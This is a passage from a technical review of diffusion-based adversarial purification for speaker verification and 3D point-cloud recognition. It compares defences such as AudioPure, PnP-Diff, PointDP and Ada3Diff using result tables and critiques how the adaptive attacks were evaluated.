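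A denoiser can follow PnP-Diff if someone needs to listen to the recording. Bai and colleagues tried AudioPure's network for this and trained a new one, DiffWavePnP, to remove PnP's particular noise. DiffWavePnP removes roughly five-sixths of the distortion energy and raises the predicted listener rating from 1.6 to 3.6.

That makes it a better test of denoising than AudioPure was. Verification got worse, with the EER rising from 1.75% to 2.35% on clean recordings and from 4.45% to 5.45% under the 50-iteration attack. This is only one comparison with one denoiser, so it supports but doesn't prove the claim that verification doesn't benefit from cleaner sound. The effect on transcription was mixed. Adding DiffWavePnP to PnP-Diff lowered Whisper's word error rate on attacked VoxCeleb recordings from 6.15% to 5.80%, but raised it on clean audiobook recordings from 3.14% to 4.83%.

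### Attacks that ignore the purifier

The table compares the defences on ECAPA-TDNN when the attacker targets only the verifier. The three white-box columns give EERs in percent, averaged over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 iterations. The FAKEBOB column gives the percentage of impersonation attempts that succeeded in that black-box attack. The times were measured on a different graphics card than in the earlier test.

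| Defence | Clean EER | MI-FGSM | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ | FAKEBOB success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 59.08 | 63.67 | 59.70 | 76.60 | – |
| DAP, retrained | 1.65 | 19.25 | 17.72 | 12.88 | 6.40 | 0.072 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 0.050 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95 | 3.85 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 3.20 | 1.085 |
| Noise, 0.005 | 2.20 | 3.95 | 3.48 | 3.40 | 4.07 | 0.006 |
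| Noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 0.006 |
| Noise, 0.02 | 4.35 | 5.13 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 2.53 | 0.006 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50 | 7.77 | 7.63 | 6.68 | 5.67 | 0.018 |
| DAC | 1.70 | 13.72 | 13.52 | 11.12 | 3.33 | 0.017 |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35 | 7.82 | 7.95 | 7.73 | 2.40 | 0.017 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 5.88 | 5.75 | 5.43 | 3.07 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75 | 3.58 | 3.25 | 3.02 | 3.40 | 0.014 |
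| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40 | 3.50 | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff + AudioPure | 1.80 | 3.55 | 3.38 | 3.03 | 3.07 | 0.091 |
| PnP-Diff + DiffWavePnP | 2.35 | 4.65 | 4.10 | 4.12 | 4.27 | 0.017 |

Plain noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 matches AudioPure almost exactly, as expected if AudioPure's denoiser does so little. PnP-Diff stops the attacks about as well as either. Its main advantage is on clean recordings, where its EER is 1.75%, compared with 2.90% for AudioPure and 2.95% for the plain noise. This is useful for a service whose users are nearly all genuine. Halving the plain noise to 0.005 is a simpler way to get part of the benefit, since it lowers the clean EER to 2.20% and weakens the defense only slightly.

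The defences that add no noise at the start did worst against the white-box attacks. They are DAP, going by this paper's account of how it works, and the three neural audio codecs, SpeechTokenizer, DAC and AcademiCodec. Codecs are meant to remove the attacker's change along with other fine detail when they compress the speech. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) uses codecs to detect attacks, and Bai and colleagues tested them as purifiers. DAC reconstructs speech so faithfully that it barely affects clean recordings, but it also preserves much of the attack. AcademiCodec is coarser, with a lower EER under attack and a higher one on clean speech.

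All three codecs, used here with their original training, did far better than the retrained codecs in the tests of the Mask Diffusion Detector, where the EER on clean speech was at least 33%.

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification*, that purifiers for speaker verification often trade off user experience against security. DAP and DAC fit that pattern. Among the older defences, they disturb genuine users least and protect least against the white-box attacks. PnP-Diff largely avoids the trade-off, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

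The FAKEBOB column makes the more destructive defences look better than they are. It measures how many impostors get past a fixed threshold, and a purifier that damages a voice lowers the scores of impostors and genuine users alike. For example, plain noise of 0.02 does better on FAKEBOB than plain noise of 0.005, although its EER is higher everywhere else in the table. The paper doesn't report how many genuine users fall below the same threshold.

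Measuring how much added noise changes the verification score can also detect attacks, without any denoising. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean recordings, noise of 0.01 detected 94.55% of attacks, AudioPure 94.75% and PnP-Diff 96.60%. The Mask Diffusion Detector, a much more elaborate system, had detected 94.10% in its own tests.

### A different amount of noise for each recording

Sample-specific noise injection, or SSNI, chooses t* separately for every input. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, designed it for images, on the reasoning that clean inputs need less noise than attacked ones. A diffusion model can estimate which direction would make an input more like its training data. This direction is called the score, and its length tends to grow with the size of the attack. SSNI averages the score over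 several noise levels and converts its length S into a purification step:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(S − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average length for clean images, τ controls how sharply the step changes, and b lets the step exceed the usual t*. On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3% and left robust accuracy at about 48%. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by two points and robust accuracy by three.

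On speech, AudioPure with SSNI did slightly worse than ordinary AudioPure in every column of the table. It also took about 22 times as long to run, which is longer than the recording lasts. Bai and colleagues had to adapt the method, so their version may not be the best possible. SSNI also has little room to reduce the number of steps here, because AudioPure already does best on this task with a single step. DiffPure runs about 100 steps on CIFAR-10, which leaves plenty of room to use fewer for a clean image. SSNI didn't consistently improve PnP-Diff either.

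### Attacks on the purifier and verifier together

Bai and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, computing gradients through both the purifier and the verifier. They write that they did this for all three white-box attacks, but they report results only for MI-FGSM with 50 iterations. The paper doesn't mention EOT, so the attacker presumably used one random draw per iteration. It also doesn't say how they computed the gradients, but ordinary backpropagation should have been enough because AudioPure runs its network only once at t* = 1.

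The table gives EERs in percent. The last column shows the results when Bai and colleagues gave the adaptive recordings directly to the verifier, without the purifier.

| Defence | Attack on verifier only | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35 | – | – |
| AudioPure | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
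| PnP-Diff | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff + AudioPure | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff + DiffWavePnP | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

Every defence did worse against an attacker who accounted for it. The gap between AudioPure and plain noise grew to 31 points, from 0.05 when the attacker ignored them. Taken at face value, this reverses the conclusion from the first experiment, because the denoiser is essential against an informed attacker even though it is redundant against an uninformed one.

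Neither denoiser improved on PnP-Diff alone, which is a reason to doubt that denoising protects the verifier. Adding AudioPure's denoiser gave an EER of 11.95%, compared with 11.15% without it, and DiffWavePnP, the denoiser that does remove noise, nearly doubled the EER.

The plain-noise result is strange because the same recordings produced an EER of 41.60% with the noise and only 2.40% without it. A change that works under every draw of the noise would probably also work with no noise, though the verifier may respond differently to noisy speech. If the change were fitted to one particular draw, it would fail without that noise. So perhaps the attack and the test used the same random numbers, in which case 41.60% is the EER against an attacker who knows the noise in advance. The paper doesn't say whether the test drew new noise. PnP-Gaussian shows the same pattern even more strongly.

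Some image studies have deliberately given attackers this knowledge. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) compares attackers who know the random draws in the forward process, the reverse process or both, and concludes that the randomness in both processes matters. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a robust accuracy of 16.8% for image purifiers in such a test. A real attacker can't predict a properly generated random draw, so the 41.60% figure may understate how safe plain noise is in practice.

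AudioPure's 10.40%, by contrast, may be too low. Its denoiser is a large network that makes gradients harder to use, and without EOT the attacker gets only one noisy gradient at a time. MI-FGSM's momentum helps a little because it averages over earlier noise draws, but those gradients were computed on earlier versions of the recording. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), which also defends with Gaussian noise, averages 16 gradients at every step of its attacks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues averaged 20, with 200 iterations on CIFAR-10. Fifty iterations weren't enough even against the undefended verifier, whose EER kept rising to 81.20% at 200.

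The same doubt applies to PnP-Diff-2, which has the lowest EER in the adaptive test at 9.35%. It leads AudioPure by about one point, and a stronger attack could easily change the order. Even if the 9.35% is right, an informed attacker raises the EER to more than seven times that of the undefended verifier on clean speech.

The adaptive results also cast doubt on the choice of t* = 1. Bai and colleagues chose it because a smaller step damages the recording less, and against uninformed attackers the extra noise at t* = 2 only made AudioPure worse. However, *ADBM* (2024) reports that image purifiers under adaptive attack kept getting more robust as the number of forward steps increased, while their clean accuracy fell. PnP-Diff-2 also resisted the adaptive attack slightly better than PnP-Diff. AudioPure may also resist it better with two or three steps, but the adaptive test included only one.

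A black-box attack on the defended system would be a useful check because it avoids the gradient problem. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) notes that FAKEBOB needs no redesign for this, because the attacker can send each query through the purifier. Bai and colleagues describe adaptive versions only of their white-box attacks. They also left DAP, SSNI and the codecs out of the adaptive test, so there are no results for these defenses against an attacker who knows about them.

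## 3D object recognition: PointDP

PointDP puts a diffusion purifier in front of a classifier that identifies objects from point clouds. Sun and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, soon after DiffPure. Sun, Wang and colleagues presented a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML in *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (2023). The ICML abstract repeats the preprint's main gains over two rival defences, 12.6 and 40.3 points of robust accuracy.

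The first reason to use a purifier is that adversarial training, the main alternative, turned out to be much weaker on point clouds than it had seemed.

### How adversarial training failed

*Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied adversarial training on three classifiers. PointNet analyses each point separately and then pools the results. DGCNN links every point to its nearest neighbours and analyses the links. PCT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and also relies on lists of neighbours.

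For the PointDP preprint, Sun and colleagues trained the same three networks with standard adversarial training and attacked them in four ways. Every object was scaled to fit a cube with edges of length 2, and the attacker could move each coordinate by up to 0.05. For a chair one metre tall, that is 2.5 centimetres along each axis. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | Nattack |
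|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8 | 52.1 | 40.5 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| DGCNN | 90.6 | 67.4 | 56.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| PCT | 89.7 | 51.3 | 47.2 | 11.4 | 6.5 |

PGD and AutoAttack use the network's gradients, while SPSA and Nattack are black-box attacks. SPSA moves every coordinate a small distance up or down at random, then makes the opposite move and compares the two losses:

slope along v ≈ [loss(x + σ · v) − loss(x − σ · v)] / (2σ)

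Here v is a list of random +1s and −1s, and σ is the size of the move. The attacker averages over many choices of v to find how to raise the loss. Nattack searches for a probability distribution of changes that usually fool the network.

On PointNet, the black-box attacks did less damage than the gradient attacks, as expected, since they use less information. On DGCNN and PCT, the black-box attacks reduced accuracy to between 5% and 12%, while the gradient attacks left it at around 50% to 70%. So these two networks were not robust, and their good results against PGD and AutoAttack came from gradient obfuscation.

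### Why neighbour lists mislead the gradient

Sun and colleagues blame the step that finds each point's neighbours. The network computes the distance from a point to all the others and passes the distances to a function called top-k, which returns the distances and indices (positions in the list of points) of the k nearest points. The network discards the distances and uses the indices to look up the neighbours' features.

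An index is a whole number, so when an attacker moves a point slightly, the index either stays the same or jumps to a different value. Its derivative is therefore zero wherever it is defined. Backpropagation can calculate how the output changes as the current neighbours move, but not how it changes when one neighbour replaces another.

Suppose the network uses each point's 20 nearest neighbours, and for one point the 20th is at distance 0.100 and the 21st at 0.102. Moving the 21st closer by 0.003 would make it one of the 20, and the network would process different features. But because it isn't one of the 20 yet, its gradient from this part of the calculation is zero. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker could cause many such swaps, and the gradient reflects none of them. SPSA can detect them because it compares the losses at two separate positions.

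This is probably only part of the explanation. Without adversarial training, ℓ∞ attacks that use gradients reduce nearly all of these classifiers to 0% accuracy, so gradients through neighbour lists are normally good enough to fool a network. Adversarial training may make these gradients less useful to an attacker, because it rewards a network for anything that defeats the attack used in training, and making the outcome depend on neighbour swaps would do that. Sun and colleagues also compare only three networks, which differ in more than their use of neighbours. The obfuscation is beyond doubt, but the evidence about its cause is circumstantial.

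PointNet++ and CurveNet, two other point-cloud classifiers, select a subset of anchor points with a highly random sampling method. According to Sun and colleagues, this makes adversarial training either fail to converge or work only for one particular sequence of random numbers. A purifier avoids both problems because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

### How much noise PointDP adds

PointDP takes a cloud of 1,024 points, runs the forward process on it for ten of the diffusion model's 200 steps, and then denoises it. Sun and colleagues chose this value (t* = 10) by experiment but don't report results for other values. They used the diffusion model that Luo and Hu (2021) built to create 3D shapes in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models for 3D Point Cloud Generation*.

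The PointDP preprint describes the noise schedule only as a straight line from a minimum variance to a maximum. In the usual settings for this diffusion model, the variance reaches 0.05 at step 200. If it starts at 0.0001, as DiffWave's does, the first ten variances add up to 0.0123. The cloud then keeps 99.4% of its size, and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of

√(1 − ᾱ₁₀) ≈ 0.11

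This is about 2.2 times the attack budget of 0.05. On the one-metre chair, the purifier scatters every point by about 5.5 centimetres along each axis, then estimates its original position. The preprint's formula for ᾱ is the continuous-time approximation that AudioPure corrected, but the error is minor here because the formula gives 0.116 over ten steps of this schedule.

AudioPure's default noise is about twelve times the attack budget, a much larger margin than PointDP's. When the budget rose to 0.46 of the noise, close to PointDP's ratio, AudioPure recognised 70% of spoken digits. Sound and shapes are too different for a strict comparison, but PointDP seems to operate closer to the point where the noise is no longer enough to counter the attack.

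The noise could exceed the budget by even less. Luo and Hu scaled their training clouds to have a variance of 1, whereas Sun and colleagues scaled theirs to fit the cube and don't mention a conversion. If PointDP does convert, the noise shrinks with the object when it is scaled back into the cube. For a sphere that just fits, the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the noise would be 0.064, barely more than the budget.

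Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 doesn't erase the attacker's change. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 0.05 gives a change of length 0.05 · √3,072 = 2.8. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the change is about 25 standard deviations long. Anyone who had both the clean and the attacked cloud could almost certainly tell which one the noisy version came from. PointDP's denoiser doesn't have either cloud to compare against, and the defence depends on it treating the change as noise.

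### Why the denoiser needs a description of the shape

Luo and Hu picture the points as particles in a heat bath that gradually drift apart. Each particle moves independently of the others, and the reverse process treats them independently too. For each point, the network calculates

predicted noise = network(noisy position of the point, step t, z)

where z is the latent code, a compressed description of the whole shape. The network has no other information about the rest of the cloud. If it sees a point floating in space, only z can tell it whether the point belongs to a chair leg or an aeroplane wing. Without z, it could only pull each point towards places where points are common in the training data as a whole. This is why Luo and Hu say that their reverse process can't produce varied shapes by itself.

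Sun and colleagues instead attribute the need for the code to the lack of texture in point clouds. That doesn't quite explain it, because the code comes from the same points and can't contain anything they don't. It can, however, give the denoiser information about the overall shape. A diffusion model for point clouds doesn't need such a code, and *Ada3Diff* (2022) purifies with a model that has none.

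The code comes from an encoder, for which Luo and Hu used a version of PointNet. They trained an encoder on one collection of shapes, used it to compute codes for the objects in ModelNet40, and gave the codes to a linear classifier, which named the right category 87.6% of the time. A full PointNet classifier working directly on the points gets 90.1% in the PointDP preprint, so the code alone is almost enough to identify an object's category.

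### Attacking the code

The defender never has the clean cloud, so PointDP computes the code from the attacked one, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) also describes. This is a weakness because the encoder processes the attacked cloud before any noise is added. DAP, the purifier for speaker verification, has the same weakness if it computes its guiding spectrogram from the attacked recording.

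Adding more noise wouldn't fix this, because the noise never reaches the code, and the denoiser must rely more on the code as the points get noisier.

Sun and colleagues recognised the risk and designed an attack for it. It works like PGD but targets the encoder:

next x = project[x + α · norm(∇ D(e(x), z_clean))]

Here e(x) is the code of the current attacked cloud, z_clean is the code of the original, D measures the distance between them, and α is the step size. The projection keeps the result within the attack budget. They tried two distances, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the sum of absolute differences, and kept whichever reduced accuracy more. Each step takes little compute because it doesn't run the diffusion model, and the attacker doesn't need to average over random noise.

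The attack pushes the code away from the original in whatever direction is easiest, which is not necessarily towards another category. The points also still hold most of the shape after ten steps of noise, so a wrong code may do limited harm. A stronger attacker would look for a change to the cloud that misleads the classifier through the points and the code together. The full gradient has a term for each:

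dL/dx = √ᾱ · ∂L/∂x_t* + (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z

L is the classifier's loss and x_t* is the noisy cloud. The first term accounts for how the attacked points affect the loss through the noise and the denoiser, and the second for how they affect it through the code. Sun and colleagues describe an attack on the whole system, but they give equations only for ∂L/∂x_t*, which belongs to the first term, and don't describe computing the second. As written, this attack treats the code as fixed, and their other attack, on the code, ignores the classifier.

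### Results when the attacker ignores PointDP

The experiments use ModelNet40, with 9,843 objects for training and 2,468 for testing, and six classifiers: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PCT, CurveNet and PointMLP. Most attacks ran for 200 steps. In the first set of tests, Sun and colleagues attacked the classifiers without PointDP, then ran the resulting adversarial point clouds through it.

The table gives their accuracies in percent. The "points added" attack inserts points, and the "points dropped" attack removes 200 of the 1,024. In those columns, the first number is the accuracy without a defence and the second is with PointDP. AdvPC is an attack designed to transfer from one network to another.

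| Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, PointDP | PGD, ℓ∞ | AdvPC, ℓ∞ | Points added | Points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.1 | 86.8 | 78.1 | 69.7 | 44.1 → 82.1 | 33.3 → 68.9 |
| PointNet++ | 92.8 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 76.6 | 19.9 → 85.1 | 69.8 → 74.1 |
| DGCNN | 92.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 35.1 → 84.8 | 64.5 → 77.3 |
| PCT | 92.8 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 20.8 → 85.5 | 53.0 → 76.3 |
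| CurveNet | 93.2 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 48.9 → 86.3 | 72.6 → 76.8 |
| PointMLP | 93.5 | 88.2 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 7.2 → 85.8 | 71.1 → 77.4 |

Sun and colleagues report that the purifier lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points on average. The six classifiers score between 90.1% and 93.5% undefended, and between 86.8% and 88.2% with PointDP. The purifier therefore seems to limit clean accuracy more than the classifier does, and using a better classifier with it helps little.

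PointDP is very effective against added points. PointMLP recognises 7.2% of these clouds without it, but with it comes within 2.4 percentage points of its accuracy on purified clean clouds. PointDP is less effective against dropped points, as expected, because it can't restore missing points. It improves the accuracy of PointNet++, CurveNet and PointMLP by only four to six percentage points. When the attacker takes PointDP into account, the improvement shrinks to between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points, and accuracy with PointNet falls to 61.3%, the lowest figure in any of the PointDP tests.

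Without a defence, DGCNN kept 64% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with PGD and AutoAttack, while other networks fell to about zero. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way DGCNN keeps regrouping its points, which lets it discard outliers. But DGCNN is also one of the two networks whose neighbour lists they blame for misleading gradient attacks, so the 64% could be another case of obfuscation. Black-box attacks on the undefended network would settle the question, but Sun and colleagues don't report any.

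### The comparison with IF-Defense and LPC

IF-Defense (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) purifies point clouds without diffusion. It first discards obvious outliers. It then estimates the object's surface with an implicit function, which classifies any location in space as inside or outside the object, and moves the points until they lie on that surface and are evenly spread. LPC (CVPR 2022) builds the cleaning step into its own classifier, so it can't protect other networks.

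The original tests of both defences mainly used Carlini-Wagner-style attacks, whose minimal changes are easy to undo. Sun and colleagues used PGD and AdvPC with a fixed perturbation budget, which the attacker can use in full.

The next table gives the average accuracy (%) over the six classifiers, calculated from the preprint's results. The two versions of IF-Defense are named after the networks they use to estimate the surface, ONet and ConvONet.

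| Attack | PointDP | IF-Defense (ONet) | IF-Defense (ConvONet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 78.5 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| AdvPC, ℓ∞ | 75.4 | 62.3 | 56.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| AdvPC, ℓ2 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 62.1 |

PointDP's four figures average 75.9%, the robust accuracy reported in the preprint's introduction. That accuracy therefore appears to have been measured only against attackers who didn't know PointDP was in use.

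PointDP's reported lead of 12.6 points over IF-Defense is measured against the average of the two IF-Defense versions. Against the better version, the lead is 10.6 points. It also varies widely with the attack, from 16 points under PGD with the ℓ∞ budget to less than four with the ℓ2 budget, where IF-Defense beats PointDP on PointNet++ by 77.5% to 75.0%. LPC trails PointDP by 40.3 points, which implies a robust accuracy of about 36%.

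Sun and colleagues acknowledge that none of these attacks was designed to counter IF-Defense or LPC. The comparison is fair in that PointDP faced the same kind of attack, but it doesn't show which defence would be most robust against an attacker who knew how it worked. They expect IF-Defense to lose more accuracy in such a test, because earlier adaptive attacks had already broken its outlier-removal step.

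The comparison may overstate IF-Defense's accuracy on clean clouds. The preprint gives ConvONet clean accuracies of 90.1, 92.8, 92.5, 92.8, 93.2 and 93.5, identical to those of the undefended classifiers. An exact match would be surprising for a purifier that repositions the points in every cloud, so it seems more likely that the row lists accuracy without purification. In that case, IF-Defense's actual effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

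The preprint also gives no results for IF-Defense when points are missing. Wu, Duan and colleagues claim that, on PointNet, it improves on earlier defences in that case by about 20 percentage points. IF-Defense spreads the remaining points evenly over an estimated surface, which could plausibly fill the gaps. Missing points are PointDP's weakest case, so IF-Defense might do better there.

### Results when the attacker targets PointDP

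Sun and colleagues tested the adaptive and black-box attacks on a fixed random sample of 128 test clouds because these attacks require a lot of computation. The table gives the defended classifiers' accuracy, in percent, under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The first results column repeats the earlier PGD figures for comparison.

| Classifier | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA-PGD | EOT-AutoAttack | AdvPC | SPSA (black-box) | Nattack (black-box) |
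|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 78.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| PointNet++ | 80.6 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | 80.3 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| PCT | 77.2 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| CurveNet | 74.8 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| PointMLP | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 78.9 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that BPDA-PGD is the strongest attack and that black-box attacks are much less effective, but under this budget BPDA-PGD is the strongest only on PCT. On DGCNN, Nattack reduces accuracy to 74.4%, while BPDA-PGD reduces it only to 79.2%. On PointNet, AdvPC reduces accuracy to 69.9%, compared with 77.1% for BPDA-PGD, and both black-box attacks are also stronger than BPDA-PGD. Their conclusion fits the ℓ2 results better, where BPDA-PGD is the strongest attack on every classifier except PointNet.

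A gradient-free attack also beats a gradient-based one against PointDP. This is the same warning sign that exposed adversarial training, but it is much weaker here. The gap between PGD and Nattack was 62 points for the adversarially trained DGCNN and about five for DGCNN behind PointDP. Five points is six clouds out of 128, few enough for chance to matter. The gap between AdvPC and BPDA-PGD on PointNet is harder to dismiss, at seven points under the ℓ∞ budget and almost ten under the ℓ2 budget.

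More worryingly, the attacker gains little by knowing about the purifier. Switching from PGD on the classifier alone to BPDA-PGD lowers accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, whereas the same kind of knowledge lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19 points. PointDP may be that hard to attack, but BPDA-PGD also evidently missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further. AdvPC, aimed at the bare PointNet with no knowledge of the purifier, reduced accuracy to 69.7%, while BPDA-PGD didn't get below 77.1% with full knowledge. A good adaptive attack should never do worse than an uninformed one, because an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's method.

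AdvPC probably succeeds because it requires each change to keep working after an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a point cloud and reconstructs it, has processed the altered cloud. A change that survives one kind of reconstruction is more likely to survive another.

#### What the results measure

It isn't clear which attacks produced some of the results. Where the preprint explains the BPDA attack, it gives the equations of the more exact adjoint method instead. Sun and colleagues also don't say how many random draws EOT averaged over, or whether BPDA-PGD used any averaging.

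They also say that the preprint's table of adaptive results includes the attack on the latent code, but no row has that label. It may be a row marked "PGD", in which accuracy is 79.9–82.9% under the ℓ∞ budget and 82.5–87.8% under the ℓ2 budget. The highest of these figures is close to the accuracy on clean clouds. If this is the attack on the code, it was among the weakest they tried, which would make sense for an attack that ignores the classifier. The result would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the code and the classifier together.

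The AdvPC attack may not be adaptive either. Across six classifiers and two budgets, AdvPC's results differ by at most 0.6 points between the adaptive and ordinary tables. Running the same attack on a random sample of 128 point clouds instead of the full test set would typically shift each accuracy by three or four points. The most likely explanation is that both tables show the same attack on the same point clouds.

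#### A lower estimate of PointDP's robustness

Taking each classifier's lowest accuracy across the attacks gives a more cautious estimate than using BPDA-PGD alone. The average falls from 77.1% to 74.3% under the ℓ∞ budget and from 73.8% to 72.1% under the ℓ2 budget. The usual standard for a set of attacks is stricter and counts a cloud as safe only if every attack fails on it. Different attacks probably succeed on different clouds, so accuracy by that standard would be lower still, but the preprint doesn't report it.

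#### Whether obfuscation can be a defence

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP, like almost all purifiers, depends on gradient obfuscation. They argue that obfuscation can still be a good defence if it is complicated enough. They say that many denoising steps add too much randomness for EOT or BPDA to model well, and that this randomness also makes it harder for black-box attackers to estimate a gradient.

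This argument has some merit, because a real attacker has to find an adversarial example, not just know that one exists. In these tests, PointDP still classified about three-quarters of the clouds correctly even under the black-box attacks, whereas the adversarially trained DGCNN and PCT failed once the attacks stopped relying on their gradients.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on which attacks have been tried. Someone could have made the same argument for the adversarially trained DGCNN until Sun and colleagues attacked it with SPSA and Nattack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, attribute much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and poor testing procedures. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out a stronger attack breaking PointDP.

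PointDP's randomness may also be less of an obstacle than has been suggested. The step-by-step denoising formula in the preprint adds no fresh noise, although the continuous-time version does. If the experiments used the formula as printed, all the randomness comes from the single draw of noise at the start, and EOT is designed to average over such draws.

An attacker also does not need the adjoint method or BPDA to save memory. The purifier runs its network only ten times, and the network handles each point separately, so ordinary backpropagation through all ten steps should fit in memory. An attack that backpropagated through both the points and the latent code, and averaged over many noise draws, would be a much stronger test of PointDP than the attacks in the preprint.

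## 3D object recognition: variable noise and denoising inside the network

PointDP adds ten steps of noise to every point cloud, attacked or not, and leaves the classifier unchanged. A later defence, Ada3Diff, chooses the amount of noise separately for each cloud. Another, PCLD, denoises the classifier's intermediate features as well as the point cloud.

### Measuring roughness

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues designed *Ada3Diff* around the idea that no single amount of noise suits every attack. Ada3Diff estimates how damaged each point cloud is from the cloud itself, and adds more noise to clouds that look more damaged.

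The estimate relies on the fact that a small patch of an ordinary surface is nearly flat. For each point, Ada3Diff takes the ten nearest neighbours, finds the plane that best fits the group, and measures the point's distance from that plane:

d = |(x − p) · n|

Here x is the point, p is the average position of the group, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane. A variant sums the distances of all points in the group. The cloud's distortion score is the average of the results over all its points.

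Suppose a point on a flat tabletop has four neighbours, each 0.1 away, in the shape of a cross. An attacker lifts the middle point by 0.05. The average height of the five points is then 0.01, so the best-fitting plane lies at that height, and the lifted point is 0.04 above it. If the attacker instead slides the point sideways by 0.05, all five points still lie on the tabletop, so the point's distance from the best-fitting plane is zero.

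The estimate can also be wrong on clean shapes. If the same point lies on the right-angled edge of a box, with two neighbours along the edge and one on each face, it is 0.028 from the best-fitting plane even though no point has been moved. That is more than two-thirds of the distance for the lifted point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong curvature, or two surfaces close together, raises the score of a clean cloud.

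Ada3Diff turns a score into an amount of noise by sorting the scores of clean objects into four equal groups. A new cloud gets 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps of noise depending on which group's range its score falls in, from 5 for the smoothest group to the maximum of 20 for the roughest. About a quarter of clean objects therefore receive the full 20 steps. A diffusion model without a latent code then denoises the cloud, and the whole procedure, including the scoring, runs four times.

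Each round adds little noise relative to the attacks, which may move a coordinate by up to 0.18, at least 3.6 times the budget in the PointDP tests. Zhang and colleagues say their 20 steps correspond to a 98.8% confidence interval of the normal distribution, which would put 0.18 at roughly 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations. The noise on each coordinate would then have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08, less than half the budget. AudioPure failed completely when the budget exceeded its noise by a much smaller margin. Repetition probably makes up for some of the difference, since fewer rounds couldn't withstand the most distorting attacks, but more than four rounds lowered accuracy.

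### Whether variable noise helps

The table gives the CurveNet classifier's accuracy on ModelNet40, in percent. The attacker knows the classifier but does not account for the purifier. 3D-Adv is an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, and AOF distorts the object's broad shape so that the change transfers between networks. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points unusually far from their neighbours. The fixed-noise rows use the same diffusion model and number of rounds as Ada3Diff.

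| Defence | Clean | 3D-Adv | PGD | AdvPC | AOF | Points added | Points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| SOR | 91.0 | 88.1 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| IF-Defense | 86.7 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| Fixed noise, 20 steps | 86.4 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 75.4 |
| Ada3Diff, up to 20 steps | 88.4 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 78.1 |
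| Fixed noise, 10 steps | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 85.6 | – | – |
| Ada3Diff, up to 10 steps | 89.7 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 | – | – |

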